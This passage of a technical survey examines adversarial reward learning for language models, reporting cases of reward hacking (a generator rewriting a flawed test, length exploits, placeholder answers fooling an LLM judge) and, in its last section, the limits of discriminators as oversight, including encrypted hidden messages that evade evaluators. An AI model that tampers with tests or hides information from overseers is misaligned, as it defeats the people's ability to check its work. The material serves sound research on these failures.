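VARL can also use an LLM judge in place of tests. For story writing, the references were 25,000 popular human-written stories from Reddit. A generated story passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred it to the human story for the same prompt. GPT-5.5, with a different prompt, made the comparisons for the final evaluation and labelled each story's tone, pacing, genre and 12 other features.

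VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone raised it slightly more, but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which was rare with every other method. VARL's stories were more varied, and their features were closer to those of human stories. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the features close to the human ones, but raised the win rate only a little.

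At a win rate of 22%, the judge still preferred the human story in most comparisons. The gate in this experiment is also a language model's judgment, so it can be fooled in ways that a unit test can't. The discriminator limits this to the extent that stories written to score well with the judge become recognisably unlike human ones.

Gemini summarised each story's plot, style and tone, and the discriminator compared the summaries rather than the stories themselves. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short as the two models reacted to each other, training became less stable, and the judge's win rate was lower. Summaries remove the length cue, but also everything else the summariser leaves out. A contradiction between two scenes would affect the score only if it appeared in the summary, so using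 summaries loses part of the benefit of scoring whole outputs.

#### Countdown-Code with a flawed test

In the last experiment, the verifier had a known flaw. It ran whichever version of the test file the generator returned, even if the generator had changed it. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy by running each solution against the original test. The generator was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters that started from supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Of these reference solutions, 10% cheated by changing the test.

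The generator soon stopped attempting the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead when it was trained on the test result alone. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy from training on the original test. Cheating became more common around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once many outputs cheated, the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign of generated work.

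A developer who knew about this flaw would restore the original test before running it, which is simpler and more reliable than using a discriminator. The experiment is relevant to flaws nobody has noticed, because nobody told the discriminator to look for changed tests. It did receive the test file, however, and a discriminator that read only the arithmetic solution would have had no direct evidence of the change.

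#### Why the KL penalty didn't prevent cheating

Damani and colleagues also tried replacing the discriminator with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model, with strengths $\beta$ of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. At every strength, more than 96% of the outputs involved cheating, compared with 1% for VARL. In the story task, a stronger penalty kept the stories more like human ones but reduced the gain in win rate. Even the strongest penalty didn't bring them as close to the human stories as VARL did.

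They attribute this to the penalty working token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. A cheating answer can reuse most of the fine-tuned model's habits and differ from an honest one in a few lines. They are right that few tokens are involved, but by the chain rule, the token penalties add up to the log-probability ratio of the whole answer. The total therefore does reflect the change, but the added penalty is very small.

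Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats in 1% of its answers and solves 20% of the problems honestly. If training makes it cheat every time, without changing how it cheats, the KL divergence is $\log 100 = 4.6$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.046, while the average test reward rises from about 0.2 to 1. A generator that solved every problem honestly could have an even smaller penalty, but it would have to learn the arithmetic, whereas changing the test works on every problem.

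A discriminator's penalty for cheating depends on how much more common cheating is among the generator's outputs than among the references, and it applies in full to each output that cheats. If 10% of the references cheat and every passing output cheats, the ideal score for a cheating output is $0.1/(0.1+1) = 0.09$, so the gated reward falls from 1 to 0.09.

#### Adding or multiplying

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. In bug fixing this made little difference, because edits that resembled human fixes could also pass the tests. On Countdown-Code, adding did much worse.

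Suppose the discriminator gives 0.6 to honest programs, whether or not they work, and 0.05 to programs that change the test. An honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and cheating always passes:

| Behaviour | Average reward, multiplied | Average reward, added |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | $0.2\times0.6 = 0.12$ | $0.2+0.6 = 0.80$ |
| Cheating | $1\times0.05 = 0.05$ | $1+0.05 = 1.05$ |

Honest attempts get more reward than cheating if they succeed more than about 8% of the time with multiplication, or more than 45% with addition. The generator started at 20%. Addition always gives a full point for passing, even when the discriminator is almost certain that the output is not a reference.

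Multiplication also has a drawback, because unlike Shum and colleagues' sum, it can't rank failed attempts. The sum is reasonable when the tests are hard to tamper with and most attempts fail, but multiplication is safer when attempts may pass the tests by cheating.

#### If most of the references cheated

The discriminator penalised cheating because it was rare among the references. If most references had contained cheating, the discriminator would have rewarded it, and the flawed test would have accepted it too. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on references that show the desired behaviour.

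A calculation shows how strongly. Assume an ideal co-trained discriminator that detects only whether a program changes the test. Honest attempts pass 60% of the time and cheating always passes. Training then settles where the two behaviours earn the same average reward:

| References that cheat | Passing outputs that cheat | All outputs that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 14% |
| 50% | 75% | 64% |
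| 90% | 97.5% | 96% |

In each row, the generator cheats more often than the references do, because cheating passes more reliably than honest attempts and the gate rewards reliability. If honest attempts always passed, the generator would cheat at the same rate as the references.

For 10%, the calculation predicts far more cheating than the 1% that Damani and colleagues measured. One possible reason is that training lasted only about 117 steps, too few for rare cheating to spread again after the discriminator had suppressed it. Another is that some of the discriminator's negatives came from around step 30, when cheating was common, which would have kept its score for cheating low. In either case, longer training might produce more cheating, so the 1% may not be the method's long-run rate. Removing cheating references before training will probably matter more than the choice of discriminator,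 since even a small share gives the generator some reward for copying them.

### A critic that chooses what to test

VARL's tests are fixed, so a program with an untested fault loses reward only if the discriminator detects the fault. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to find such faults. The critic reads a generated program and proposes one test that the program is likely to fail, and an external validator runs the test. If the program fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the program passes, the rewards are reversed. The critic isn't a discriminator, because it never learns to tell references from generated outputs.

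The reasoning behind this is that a program is correct only if it meets every requirement, so its worst result over all possible tests decides the matter. Running every possible test is impossible, but a good critic would find the one that fails. In the notation of the adversarial game, with $R$ equal to 1 if output $a$ passes test $c$, training aims for

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(a,c)]$$

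With this method, a critic can't penalize a program for its style, because the reward drops only if the program fails an actual test. But the method also needs a validator that can determine the correct result for any test the critic proposes. For code, *RLAC* used a model-generated solution as the standard, which can itself be wrong.

The following table gives average scores over five families of programming benchmarks for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters:

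| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| All available tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC beats training with all the tests by less than one point. Its clearer advantage is that it ran fewer tests during training, about 192,000 compared with 7.86 million. Much of that reduction comes from using 2,000 problems instead of 22,000, which alone would cut the number of tests about elevenfold. The critic's selection accounts for the remaining factor of nearly four.

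The reward model, trained on about 300,000 pairs of programs, made the base model worse on average. *RLAC* attributes this to errors in the tests used to create those pairs, which the generator could exploit as its programs became less like those the reward model was trained on.

A frozen critic had a related problem, in that it kept proposing small variations of its earlier tests, and the generator learned to avoid those failures without becoming much more correct. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the final programs was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the generator solved 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the co-trained one, a difference of two problems.

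In a second task, writing short biographies, the validator used Wikipedia to check the facts that the critic doubted. With a frozen critic, 82.5% of the generator's stated facts were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a co-trained critic. But the generator trained with the frozen critic reached this accuracy by stating fewer facts. Its correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8, while co-training raised the number to 21.6. An external check can establish that a doubted fact is true, but it doesn't encourage the generator to include facts that the critic doesn't doubt.

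## How generators exploit learned evaluators

RLAC's generator learned to avoid the tests that a frozen critic usually proposed, without becoming much more correct. A learned score that stays fixed during training has the same weakness. Reinforcement learning raises the average score, which is highest when the generator writes only top-scoring outputs, whether they are good or the evaluator is wrong about them.

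Suppose a generator writes 1,000 equally good answers to a prompt, and their scores differ only by noise with a standard normal distribution. The highest score will be about 3.2 above the mean, and all of that apparent gain is error. If quality also varies, independently of the noise and by the same amount, the highest score will be about 4.6 above the mean. Half of that gain is error, so the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

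Noise that is independent for each answer does limited harm in training, because a generator can't predict which answers will be scored too high on a new prompt. An error tied to a general feature, such as length, does more harm because the generator can learn the feature on some prompts and apply it to all of them.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace such errors to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Strong optimisation also moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score is least reliable. This account organises known failures but doesn't predict when a particular score will fail.

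### Over-optimisation

With normally distributed errors, choosing from more outputs never makes the chosen one worse on average. Quality falls only if the evaluator makes some large errors. Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution and the evaluator measures it exactly, except that one output in 1,000 has a quality of −3 and gets a score of 5. A developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score:

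| Outputs generated | Average score of the chosen output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.35 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | −3.00 |

The score keeps rising, while quality rises at first and then collapses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as true quality and trained smaller preference reward models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones and tracked both scores. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

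$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the first curve peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 samples, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, or about 24 million samples.

Larger reward models allowed larger gains in the true score. A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect resembled that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

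Their curves describe frozen reward models. When a developer keeps retraining the evaluator, each update changes which outputs score best, so no single curve describes the whole run. A larger discriminator helped RAL on Countdown-Code but did not help GAD's 3B generator, so the advantage of size has only partly carried over. Newer experiments can also withhold a verifier from training and use it to measure over-optimisation against real correctness instead of against another reward model.

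### What generators did to frozen evaluators

Chi and colleagues compared GAD with a version that froze the discriminator during reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned the generator on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one epoch, then held it fixed while they trained the discriminator for two epochs to tell the generator's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning with this discriminator as the reward, the generator was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers to the test prompts averaged 329.

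The density ratio can explain how a discriminator trained on answers of ordinary length comes to favour very long ones. Suppose the references' lengths have a normal distribution with a mean of 330 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and the generator's have a mean of 300 and the same spread. For an answer of $x$ tokens, the ideal logit is

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = 0.003\,(x - 315)$$

An answer of 330 tokens scores 0.51 and one of 1,300 tokens scores 0.95, although practically no reference is that long. The ratio is correct because 1,300-token answers are extremely rare in both sets but less rare among the references. It stops being correct once the lengths of the generator's answers shift. If the generator's average length reached 1,300 tokens and the developer refitted the discriminator, the logit would become $-0.097\,(x-815)$, and a 1,300-token answer would score almost zero.

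Wiliński and colleagues' frozen discriminator failed in the same way, so length seems to be a common first exploit.

Chi and colleagues report no reward hacking with co-training, but their way of choosing checkpoints makes that finding more likely. They saved each model every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. A run could therefore have produced overlong answers for a while and still yielded a good result. The answers they reported for GAD were also longer than GPT-5-Chat's, so co-training may have limited the growth in length without eliminating it.

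Bou and colleagues used a frozen LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge in their experiment on biomedical abstracts. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a randomly chosen real one, and the generator received a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract as real and 0 otherwise. The judge's prompt described the real abstracts as medical and biomedical. The reward rose steadily over 2,000 steps. By then, 125 of 128 generated abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. In both of the published examples, the oysters spend 28 days in polluted water and have an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres.

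This subject isn't biomedical by Bou and colleagues' definition. Haiku, the judge, could apply that definition, since they also used it with a different prompt to measure how many abstracts were biomedical. It could detect the fault when asked only about the subject, but the fault didn't determine the outcome of its comparisons.

Haiku also judged each pair separately, so it had no information about how often the generator repeated itself. A co-trained discriminator also scores one abstract at a time, but its training data include the repetition. If 98% of generated abstracts are about oysters and microplastics and only one in 10,000 reference abstracts is, the ideal score for such an abstract is 0.0001.

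The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because RAL's discriminator was also a different model, had trained on the reference abstracts, scored abstracts one at a time and gave a graded reward. Freezing a copy of that discriminator partway through training would be a cleaner test, and Chi and colleagues' comparison comes closer to that.

### The judge that filled in the answers

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) describe an exploit that depended on the judge's ability to write. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to propose research ideas. Each training example came from an accepted machine learning paper. The generator received the research question, and an LLM judge received the question, the generated idea and the paper's abstract. The reward was 1 if the judge decided the idea matched the method in the abstract, and 0 otherwise.

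Some outputs contained no idea, only placeholders such as "... the answer part ...". The judge, which had the abstract in its input, supplied the missing idea in the reasoning it wrote before its verdict. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a close match and gave a reward of 1.

A discriminator like RAL's has less opportunity to make this mistake, because it receives no correct answer to copy and returns one token without reasoning. Co-training would also help. Real abstracts don't contain placeholders, so a discriminator could quickly learn to reject them.

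Salimi and colleagues instead improved the frozen judge. They tried more than fifty prompts and replaced the single judge with three copies of a 120-billion-parameter model. Two copies analyse and debate the match, and the third decides. They tested each version on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. Precision, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, rose from 0.85 with a single call to 0.91 with one analyst and 1.00 with the full debate.

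Perfect precision on this set gives only limited assurance that the judge will resist exploitation. The examples came from earlier training runs, and Salimi and colleagues used them to choose the design. Even if the judge had rewarded all 177 examples and been right each time, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. In the calculation above, one bad output in 1,000 was enough to ruin the selection. The debate also uses more compute for each reward, because it makes several calls to a large model instead of one.

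### Blind spots, collapse and copied flaws

Such failures have three causes. One is a blind spot, where the evaluator gives a high score to an output that a better comparison with the references would reject. GAD's very long answers and the placeholders are examples.

Collapse is a loss of variety that can happen even when every individual score is correct. If one valid answer scores slightly above the others, a generator trained against a fixed score gets the highest score by repeating that answer. The oyster abstracts combine collapse with a blind spot, because they were both repetitive and about the wrong subject.

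A generator can also copy flaws that the references contain, such as dividing by a quantity in a proof without checking that it is nonzero. In that case the discriminator is working correctly, and better training makes the generator copy the flaws more faithfully.

A developer can separate these causes by training a new, more capable discriminator on the references and the final outputs:

| Failure | New discriminator | Further evidence | Main remedy |
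|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | Tells the two sets apart | The old score stays high while independent measures of quality fall | Retrain or improve the evaluator |
| Collapse | Tells them apart by repeated content | Outputs resemble one another more than the references do | Co-train the discriminator |
| Copied flaw | Can't tell them apart | A verifier or an expert finds the same flaw in the references | Correct or remove the faulty references |

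Testing a generator for collapse requires a large discriminator. Arora and colleagues' theorem implies that a small one may not detect that the generator is repeating a limited set of good outputs.

### Why co-training doesn't settle the matter

Co-training removes exploits that need a fixed score, as the refitted length example shows, but the two models may then go round in circles. Suppose every reference has the same length, every generated answer differs from it by $x$, and the discriminator scores length alone with a weight $w$. The generator lengthens its answers when $w$ is positive. The discriminator lowers $w$ when the generated answers are too long and raises it when they are too short. In suitable units,

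$$\frac{dx}{dt} = w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -x$$

If the answers start out too long, $w$ falls below zero and they get shorter. When they reach the right length, $w$ is at its lowest, so they keep shrinking and become too short. The discriminator then raises $w$, and the cycle repeats. Because $x^2 + w^2$ stays constant, the swings never die out. Real discriminators have more features and real answers vary in length, but VARL's stories did swing between long and short when its discriminator received the full text.

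Forgetting can cause another kind of cycle. Once the generator stops using an exploit, examples of it disappear from the discriminator's training data. Training then no longer keeps the exploit's score low, and if the score drifts upwards, the exploit works again.

Cai and colleagues attribute RARO's worst failure to forgetting by the discriminator. When they trained the discriminator only on current answers, its reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps. They conclude that the generator was cycling through patterns that each succeeded for a while. Eventually the discriminator labeled every pair a tie, and the generator stopped improving. The full method, which draws half of the discriminator's examples from earlier training, avoided this failure and was about six points more accurate on DeepMath.

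Earlier answers didn't stabilise training on every task. When RARO trained models to write poems, the rewards of both roles still oscillated. The validation score also oscillated, but trended upwards overall. Cai and colleagues leave open how much of this is harmful instability and how much reflects the many equally good ways to write a poem.

In RAL's experiments on abstracts, the generator's reward and the discriminator's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern. A new feature briefly raised the reward, then the discriminator learned to recognise it and the reward fell. Bou and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum that leads the generator towards deeper properties. The pattern alone can't show whether the generator is progressing or cycling.

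The run on grant abstracts offers better evidence. The discriminator's accuracy on new outputs repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on older outputs stayed high, so the generator probably could not have fooled it by returning to an earlier pattern. However, the discriminator had trained on many of those older outputs, so its high accuracy on them is partly due to memorization. The share of LLM judges that the generator fooled also fluctuated during training, so the result depends on when training stops.

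#### A reward with a changing meaning

Scores of 0.6 at step 500 and step 1,500 are relative to two different generators. The reward can therefore stay flat while the generator improves, or rise while it exploits the discriminator. The discriminator's accuracy is also ambiguous. In RAL's multiplication task, accuracy approached chance as the generator became almost always correct, though scores still tended to be higher for answers with smaller errors. Accuracy near chance could also mean that the discriminator is too weak to find the remaining differences.

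Developers need an independent measure to decide when to stop. Bou and colleagues had a verifier for multiplication, but they relied mainly on LLM judges for open-ended text, as did Chi and colleagues. LLM judges also miss some flaws.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a generator and an evaluator can adapt to each other while preserving a shared blind spot. Co-training removes only exploits the discriminator can learn to detect. It won't teach RAL's discriminator that a grant abstract's preliminary results are invented, or reveal information hidden in an output in a form the discriminator can't recognise.

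The loop also slows training. A training step with RARO took 310 seconds on Countdown and 330 on DeepMath, compared with 270 and 250 for training with a verifier. RARO also needed more steps, as RAL did.

### Training on earlier negatives

The most common remedy for forgetting is to keep some of the generator's earlier outputs in the discriminator's training data. The methods differ in how far back they go:

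| Method | Share of examples from earlier training | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent negatives | One half | The last 16 steps |
| RARO | One half | The whole run |
| RAL, grant abstracts | One third | The last 500 generator batches |

Ma and colleagues ran the most careful test. They trained GAD with and without persistent negatives, giving both versions the same warm-up, data order and number of discriminator examples, and repeated each comparison with three random seeds. Old answers trained only the discriminator, while the generator's updates used fresh ones. Three LLM judges scored the results as in GAD, with 50 for parity with the answers they compared against. The figures are averages over four sets of prompts:

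| Generator and judge | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, judge Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judge Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judge Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

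Persistent negatives added 1.0 to 2.0 points to these averages and improved the result in all 24 combinations of generator, judge and prompt set. The 24 results aren't independent, because they share prompts and answers. The scores don't control for answer length, which also complicated GAD's original results. Still, the gain is about as large as GAD's lead over supervised fine-tuning, and the method needs no additional discriminator examples.

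Ma and colleagues also tracked the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored GPT-5-Chat's answer above the generator's. In one run with 748 updates, accuracy fell below chance six times with GAD and once with persistent negatives. Its standard deviation was 0.087 with GAD and 0.068 with persistent negatives. One run is little evidence, and six dips in 748 measurements suggest that GAD was already fairly stable. Accuracy averaged about 90% for both methods, so the discriminator could easily tell the generators' answers from GPT-5-Chat's for most of the training.

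The reason for the gain is less certain. Ma and colleagues argue that old negatives keep the discriminator from forgetting failures that the generator might repeat, such as hallucinations. A pool that covers 16 steps can do this only if the failure returns within 16 steps, whereas RARO's oscillations began after 300 steps. The pool may instead help by averaging out variation between batches. Ma and colleagues also had the two final discriminators rank the same answers and found an average correlation of 0.80. The pool therefore did change the reward, but this doesn't establish that the change caused the better results.

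Old negatives also bias the score. Suppose answer A makes up 80% of the references and 80% of the generator's current answers, but made up only 20% of its earlier ones. The ideal discriminator should be indifferent between A and B. If half the negatives are old, A makes up 50% of them, and A's score exceeds B's by

$$\log\frac{0.8/0.5}{0.2/0.5} = \log 4 = 1.39$$

The reward pushes the generator's share of A beyond that of the references, to more than 80%. Ma and colleagues prove that old negatives reduce the total error if they lower the variance by more than the squared bias. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.6, a bias of 0.5 reduces the total error to $0.6+0.25=0.85$, but a bias of 0.7 raises it to 1.09. The theorem doesn't establish which case applies in practice. A pool with a short history of negatives limits the bias, while a longer history protects better against forgetting.

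### Averaging, skipping and staying close

For grant abstracts, RAL kept two copies of the discriminator. One trained on new examples, and the other supplied the rewards. After each update, the weights of the reward copy moved 0.5% of the way towards those of the trained copy. This smooths sudden changes in the reward but delays corrections. If the trained copy changed at once to reject a new exploit, the reward copy would take about 139 updates to move halfway to the new weights.

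In the length game, delay makes the swings larger. If the generator responds to the weight from a short time $\delta$ ago, its equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = w(t-\delta) \approx w + \delta x$$

and the extra term pushes the length further from that of the references. Old negatives cause a similar delay in the discriminator's response. Both remedies can therefore reduce noise or forgetting and still worsen overshooting. Bou and colleagues didn't test the averaged copy or the earlier negatives separately, so their contribution to RAL's results is unknown.

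RAL skips discriminator updates to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator. While updates are skipped, the discriminator is frozen and open to the exploits described above. RAL limits this by forcing an update after at most 20 skipped steps for multiplication and 50 for the other tasks. GAD's frozen discriminator lasted about 300 steps, so a limit of 50 seems reasonably safe, though a faster-learning generator would need a shorter one.

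Of these remedies, only a KL penalty damps the swings in the length game. If the starting model's answers have the right length, the penalty adds a term $-\gamma x$ to the generator's equation, which makes the swings shrink over time.

The KL penalty is less effective against an exploit that the discriminator fails to correct. Cai and colleagues give the standard result that, under a fixed reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best generator produces each output with probability proportional to $q_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $q_0$ is the output's probability under the starting model. The run that ended in oyster abstracts used $\beta = 0.05$, the strongest penalty in any of RAL's experiments. At that strength, raising an output's reward from 0.5 to 1 multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the starting model chose a subject once in 10,000 abstracts, and abstracts on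 that subject earned a reward of 1 while all others earned 0.5, the subject would grow to 69% of abstracts, ignoring GRPO's rescaling. GAD and RARO used a $\beta$ of 0.001, which allows far larger changes.

Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would reduce the factor to 2.7 and keep the oyster abstracts rare. But if a generator solved a problem in 1% of attempts and correct solutions earned the same reward advantage, the same $\beta$ would let its success rate rise only to about 2.7%.

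## Whether a discriminator can serve as oversight

Developers can catch many exploits by reading the outputs, but oversight is harder when a system's work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check. A discriminator is attractive in those cases because nobody has to define good work. Developers only need examples from a person they trust, and the discriminator learns to tell the system's work from that person's.

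### The argument from indistinguishability

The case for this kind of oversight goes as follows:

1. No available discriminator can tell the system's outputs from those of a trusted person.
2. The two sets of outputs therefore agree on every property that such discriminators can test.
3. The person's outputs are acceptable, so the system's outputs are acceptable too.

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on the website Arbital, uses Sudoku to show the argument's appeal. In the example, the person being imitated always solves the puzzle and the imitator can't. A discriminator can check whether every row, column and box contains each digit once, so it recognises the imitator's failures even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle. By the same reasoning, if the person accepts correction and never sabotages a colleague's work, a discriminator would easily distinguish the person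 from a system that did otherwise.

Step 2 holds only approximately in practice. Suppose no available discriminator gives the two sets average scores that differ by more than $\varepsilon$, and one of these discriminators returns 1 for outputs with a certain fault and 0 for all others. Its average score is then the rate of the fault, so

$$\Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{system}) \le \Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{person}) + \varepsilon$$

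If the person's outputs never contain the fault and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, 1% of the system's outputs could still contain it. If no available discriminator can test for the fault, the argument doesn't limit how often it occurs. The argument also applies only to the kinds of task on which the developers compared the two sets.

### Faults that are hard to detect in the output

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, points out that a discriminator that can assess grammar but not content would only train a system to write grammatical answers. A stronger discriminator would fix this but leave other problems. About half of the human readers took RAL's grant abstracts for real ones, while LLM judges still recognized most of them as fake.

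Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that some faults are easier to commit than to detect. A system can copy a picture by altering one existing picture, but an evaluator has to compare the result with every existing picture to confirm that it is original. Taylor and colleagues apply the argument to a system that plagiarises a novel. If the system rewrites the sentences, a text search may find nothing, although anyone who read the two books side by side would notice the copying. An evaluator can therefore be more capable than the system it oversees and still miss the fault.

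Hidden messages are the extreme case. A digital picture stores each colour value as a number, usually from 0 to 255, and people can't see a change of one. The lowest-order bits of a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel picture with three colour values per pixel can hold 375,000 bytes, enough for the text of a novel. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that draws cats and hides a message in these bits, which would otherwise be random. It encrypts the message with the recipient's public key, so only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Without that key, the encrypted bits look random too, so even a very intelligent evaluator has no effective way to tell which pictures contain a message.

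An ideal discriminator with unlimited computation could break the encryption and score such pictures near zero, but any discriminator people could build would score them at about one half. The score's theoretical meaning as a density ratio therefore doesn't help detect these pictures.

### A hidden signal in CycleGAN

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a hidden signal that arose in ordinary training. CycleGAN trains one generator, $F$, to turn aerial photographs into maps and another, $G$, to turn maps into aerial photographs. Discriminators compare the generators' outputs with real maps and photographs. A further loss, $\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert$, penalises differences between a photograph $x$ and $G$'s reconstruction of it from the map.

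A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, but $G$ reconstructed photographs accurately from generated maps. It reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, for example, although the roof appeared solid grey in the map. Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast and found fine variation in areas that looked blank. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, as did saving the map as a JPEG.

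Amplifying a real map didn't reveal this signal, so, unlike with an encrypted message, a better discriminator could have learned to detect it. CycleGAN's discriminator didn't prevent it. The reconstruction loss rewarded $F$ for storing the missing details, and $G$ learned to read them. An overseer therefore needs to check whether anything else in training rewards a model for encoding information that the discriminator misses, such as a reward shared by a model that writes notes and another that uses them.

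Removing a hidden signal can be easier than detecting it. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses CycleGAN to generate microscope images of cell nuclei for training another network to outline nuclei. Adding a filter that removes fine detail from the images improved the second network's results on two public datasets. A developer could similarly replace the lowest-order bits of every cat picture with fresh random bits. This works only if the developer knows where information could be hidden and can change that part of the output without losing anything important.

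### Rare failures

Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 outputs. A batch of 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance ($0.9999^{1000}$) of containing no such mistake. Developers would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one, and they would still have to recognise it. Over a million tasks, the system would make the mistake about 100 times.

Training against a discriminator does little about mistakes this rare. If the person never makes the mistake, an ideal discriminator scores it zero and the system's other outputs about one half, so the mistake lowers the average reward by only 0.00005. A real discriminator also has few examples of the mistake to learn from, and it has none if the mistake occurs only under conditions that the training prompts never include. For systems whose small errors could be catastrophic, Taylor and colleagues want much stronger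 guarantees, such as no significant mistakes after a certain period.

### When the system and the person have different abilities

Christiano also raised the problem of a system that can't do the task the way the person does. Suppose the person stacks blocks quickly, and 99% of the towers stand. When the system stacks quickly, its tower always falls, but when it stacks slowly, the tower stands. If it currently tries each method half the time, the ideal discriminator gives these scores:

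| What the system does | Ideal score if the discriminator observes the stacking | Ideal score if it receives only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks quickly, tower falls | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stacks slowly, tower stands | 0 | 0.66 |

When the discriminator can see how a tower is stacked, training favours fallen towers over slowly stacked ones, because the person occasionally drops a tower but never works slowly. Hiding the method from the discriminator solves this. RAL likewise hides the generator's reasoning, so its discriminator cannot directly oversee that reasoning.

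Imitation provides no standard for work beyond the person's ability. If a system designs a better bridge than the person could, a discriminator can learn only that the design is unusual. The calculation with references that are correct 95% of the time showed that an ideal discriminator rewards mistakes once the system makes fewer of them than the person does. This is a serious limit because people most need help overseeing the most capable systems.

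### Scoring the person's work instead

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators* discusses an alternative it calls retrodiction. The system has to give a probability to each answer the person actually wrote, and its score is the logarithm of that probability. Supervised fine-tuning of ordinary language models uses the same objective.

The page lists avoiding the problem of hidden messages as an advantage. A system that put a message in every picture would give a very low probability to the person's own pictures, whose lowest-order bits are random. The protection is much weaker if the messages are rare. Suppose the system matches the person exactly, except that it hides messages in a share $\varepsilon$ of its pictures. This raises its average loss by at most $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.01 nats if 1% of pictures contain messages and 0.0001 nats if one in 10,000 does.

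An imitator may also be unable to calculate the probability of an answer it can produce. If a person multiplies two large secret primes and writes down only the product, an imitator can easily do the same. But to give that product the right probability, it would have to work out whether the number is a product of two such primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer. Models that reason before answering have a similar problem, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

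The likelihood also doesn't directly show whether a system does the task well. A loss of 5 nats could mean that the system gives the correct Sudoku grid a probability of only 0.7%, or that it solves every puzzle but can't predict which of 150 equally common remarks the person will add.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person work in a way the system can copy. The person always completes the task but also tries to make the discriminator attribute the work to the system. Training rewards the system for work the discriminator attributes to the person.

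In the block example, the person could start stacking slowly half the time. If the slow towers always stand, the ideal score for a slow tower rises from 0 to 0.5 and the score for a fallen tower drops to 0.01, so training now favours the method that works.

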